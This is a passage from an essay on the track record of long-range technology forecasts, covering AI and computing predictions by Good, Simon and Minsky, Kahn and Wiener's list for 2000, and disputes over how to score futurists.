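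How close the technology already was to the forecast target seems to matter at least as much. In 1958, engineers were already building circuits within a factor of 20 of the speed Good forecast for 1968. By contrast, chess programs could barely play when Simon and Newell predicted that one would beat everyone within ten years. Near targets are easier to forecast, but forecasters can identify them only by measuring how far the technology still has to go.

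### Stakes and hedges

Having a stake in the outcome does not seem to explain why some of these forecasts did better than others. Simon, Newell and Minsky had careers in AI, and their ratios run from 2.0 to 6.9. But Moore had at least as much to gain from the success of integrated circuits and was nearly right, while Bellman had no obvious stake in draughts and his ratio was 4.2. Good did not work in AI, apart from a few weeks at IBM, and his dates for thinking machines were about as bad as Simon's. A stake may still matter in other fields. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, though these could have been honest mistakes.

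Expertise did not help much with dates either. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) report in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that published dates for human-level AI show no sign of converging, and that there is no visible difference between the dates given by experts and by other people. One of their cases is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. In it, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and a colleague at IBM expected a selected group to make a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, but it was wildly wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider whom AI researchers disliked, was much more accurate.

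They also conclude that forecasts from an explicit model do better than forecasts from judgment, and suggest testing such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. Moore's law passes this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it, provided that industrial civilisation and perhaps a free market survived. Good's forecast of a billion pulses a second does less well, because clock rates would have stopped short of that figure if the limit on voltage had come somewhat earlier.

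Good was more accurate in some forecasts he hedged than in one he stated confidently. He wrote "perhaps" about the speed of parts and was exactly right, and he called the chess machine "an open question" and was not far off. He wrote "surely" about large computers and was wrong by more than a factor of two. Bellman thought his forecast was "safe". This sample is far too small to prove anything, and Good's forecast of 20 years was wrong even with his most careful hedge, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". A hedge shows readers how much to rely on a date but doesn't make the date more accurate, and Good's "surely" deserved less weight than it appeared to.

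### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on work at the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to grade each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

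The panel judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts correct. Those it rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. Those it rated lowest included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field reached half. He attributes this to the steady fall in the cost of electronics, which let more people experiment and so led to further falls.

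By the same standard, which requires an innovation to arrive on time, only two or three of the sixteen dated forecasts in the table succeeded, all about parts or memory. This rate is lower than 80 per cent mostly because people were forecasting different things. Businesses needed only cheaper and better computers of a kind that already existed in 1967, while a machine that thinks needed methods that nobody had.

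In *The future is not what it used to be*, an economist's review of the same list, Kay (1998) makes a similar point about the other fields. Anyone who had extrapolated from past progress in 1966 would have greatly overestimated later progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kay also notes that some forecasts failed for reasons other than engineering, such as automated grocery shops, which were feasible but which people did not want.

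However, Kahn and Wiener seem to have been too confident in their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, at even odds give or take a factor of five, which is a probability of 17 to 83 per cent. This implies that they thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83 per cent likely, whereas their first statement alone could have meant only that each had a good chance. Fewer than half arrived. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure in studies of general knowledge are usually right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

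### Three science-fiction writers

Kahn was famous for forecasting, so his record may be a poor guide to other people's. In 2022, for a study Karnofsky had requested, Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin and colleagues at Arb Research scored technology predictions by three people famous as novelists, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and rated how difficult each prediction had been. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The lower figures in the third column count every unclear case as wrong.

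| Writer | Right / wrong / unclear or near miss | Share right if all unclear cases are wrong | Share right without unclear cases | Same, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 35% | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 40% | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 28% | 32% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning an expedition. He also predicted that telephone screens would show documents and photographs, but he was wrong about three-dimensional television in transparent cubes. Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively, Heinlein badly and Clarke somewhere in between, and that we could hardly expect better from people who put in so little effort. So more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

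Dan Luu, a programmer who scored a different group of futurists, thinks this assessment is far too generous. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and counted a prediction as right only if it was true as written. By that standard, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts of accelerating progress, was right on 7 per cent of his predictions, the physicist Michio Kaku on 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon on 10 per cent. Luu objects that Arb Research marked as right some predictions that something "may well" happen, and that Karnofsky left out near misses instead of counting them as wrong. Karnofsky had already argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to hope that futurists do well.

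Volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, from 1 for true to 5 for false. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, recalculates the results after removing graders who skipped many questions. Three of the 105 predictions count as true if the average grade has to round to 1, six if the median has to be 1, and 14 if the most common grade has to be 1. The reply also objects to treating every miss alike, because a forecast made in 1960 for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is wrong in a very different way from one made for 1965 that never comes true.

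An error ratio handles that case better than a hit rate, because it gives the forecast that was a year late a score of 1.02. Luu's strict rule against grading anything that "may" happen would probably also exclude Good's best forecast, "perhaps a million times as fast". But Luu is right that scorers can make anybody look good if they credit every "perhaps" that comes true and excuse every one that doesn't.

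Luu found that the better forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, mostly for five to ten years ahead. But Luu chose these people from memory and admits that this may have favoured those who turned out to be right. Simon and Minsky knew their subject as well as anyone, so knowledge alone does not make forecasts accurate. It probably helps most when the technology already exists and the question is how quickly it will spread or improve.

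### Lucky survivors, vague claims and friends

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but concluded that he could learn little from the record. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, had little reason to be accurate and often wrote too vaguely to score. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending a trend or polling educated people, so nobody could tell whether they had been hard to make. He commissioned a further study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, and found its results hard to learn from too.

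A forecast is easier to check when it predicts a measurable quantity. In 1972, one forecaster predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005, after 33 years instead of 28, which gives an error ratio of 1.2. In 1964, another forecaster predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer counts as one.

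The same problems affect any verdict on Good, and so does his fame. People still read his 1965 monograph largely because AI succeeded. If it had failed, few would care what he thought about switching times, just as few now look up who predicted human hibernation. Scorers could guard against this by choosing forecasters by a rule unrelated to their success. For example, they could check every forecast made by speakers at the Philadelphia computer conference of December 1958, or every forecast in the volume of *Advances in Computers* that contains Good's monograph.

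Hindsight also affects how a scorer reads a single sentence. Good's "a million times as fast" has a ratio of 1.0 if he was comparing with neurons and at least 6.8 if he was comparing with the electronics of 1958. The context strongly favours neurons, but a scorer who knows the outcome will be tempted to find the context convincing. It would be safer for one person to define success from the original text alone before another looks up what happened. If two readings remain plausible, the scorer should report both scores. Arb Research added another safeguard by offering readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

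The forecasters also influenced one another. Good learned from Turing, Simon worked with Newell, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the AI forecasts in one large collection came from just three groups of people. If every pair among n forecasts has errors with a correlation of ρ, they reveal as much about the average error as

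n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, a dozen forecasts are worth fewer than two.

Different forecasting methods can also share errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a cost trend over time with forecasts that predict cost from the total number of units produced. In the great majority of cases, both methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Someone scoring forecasts can allow for this by counting each group of colleagues or family of methods only once, and by looking for forecasters who had neither met nor read Good, Turing or Simon.
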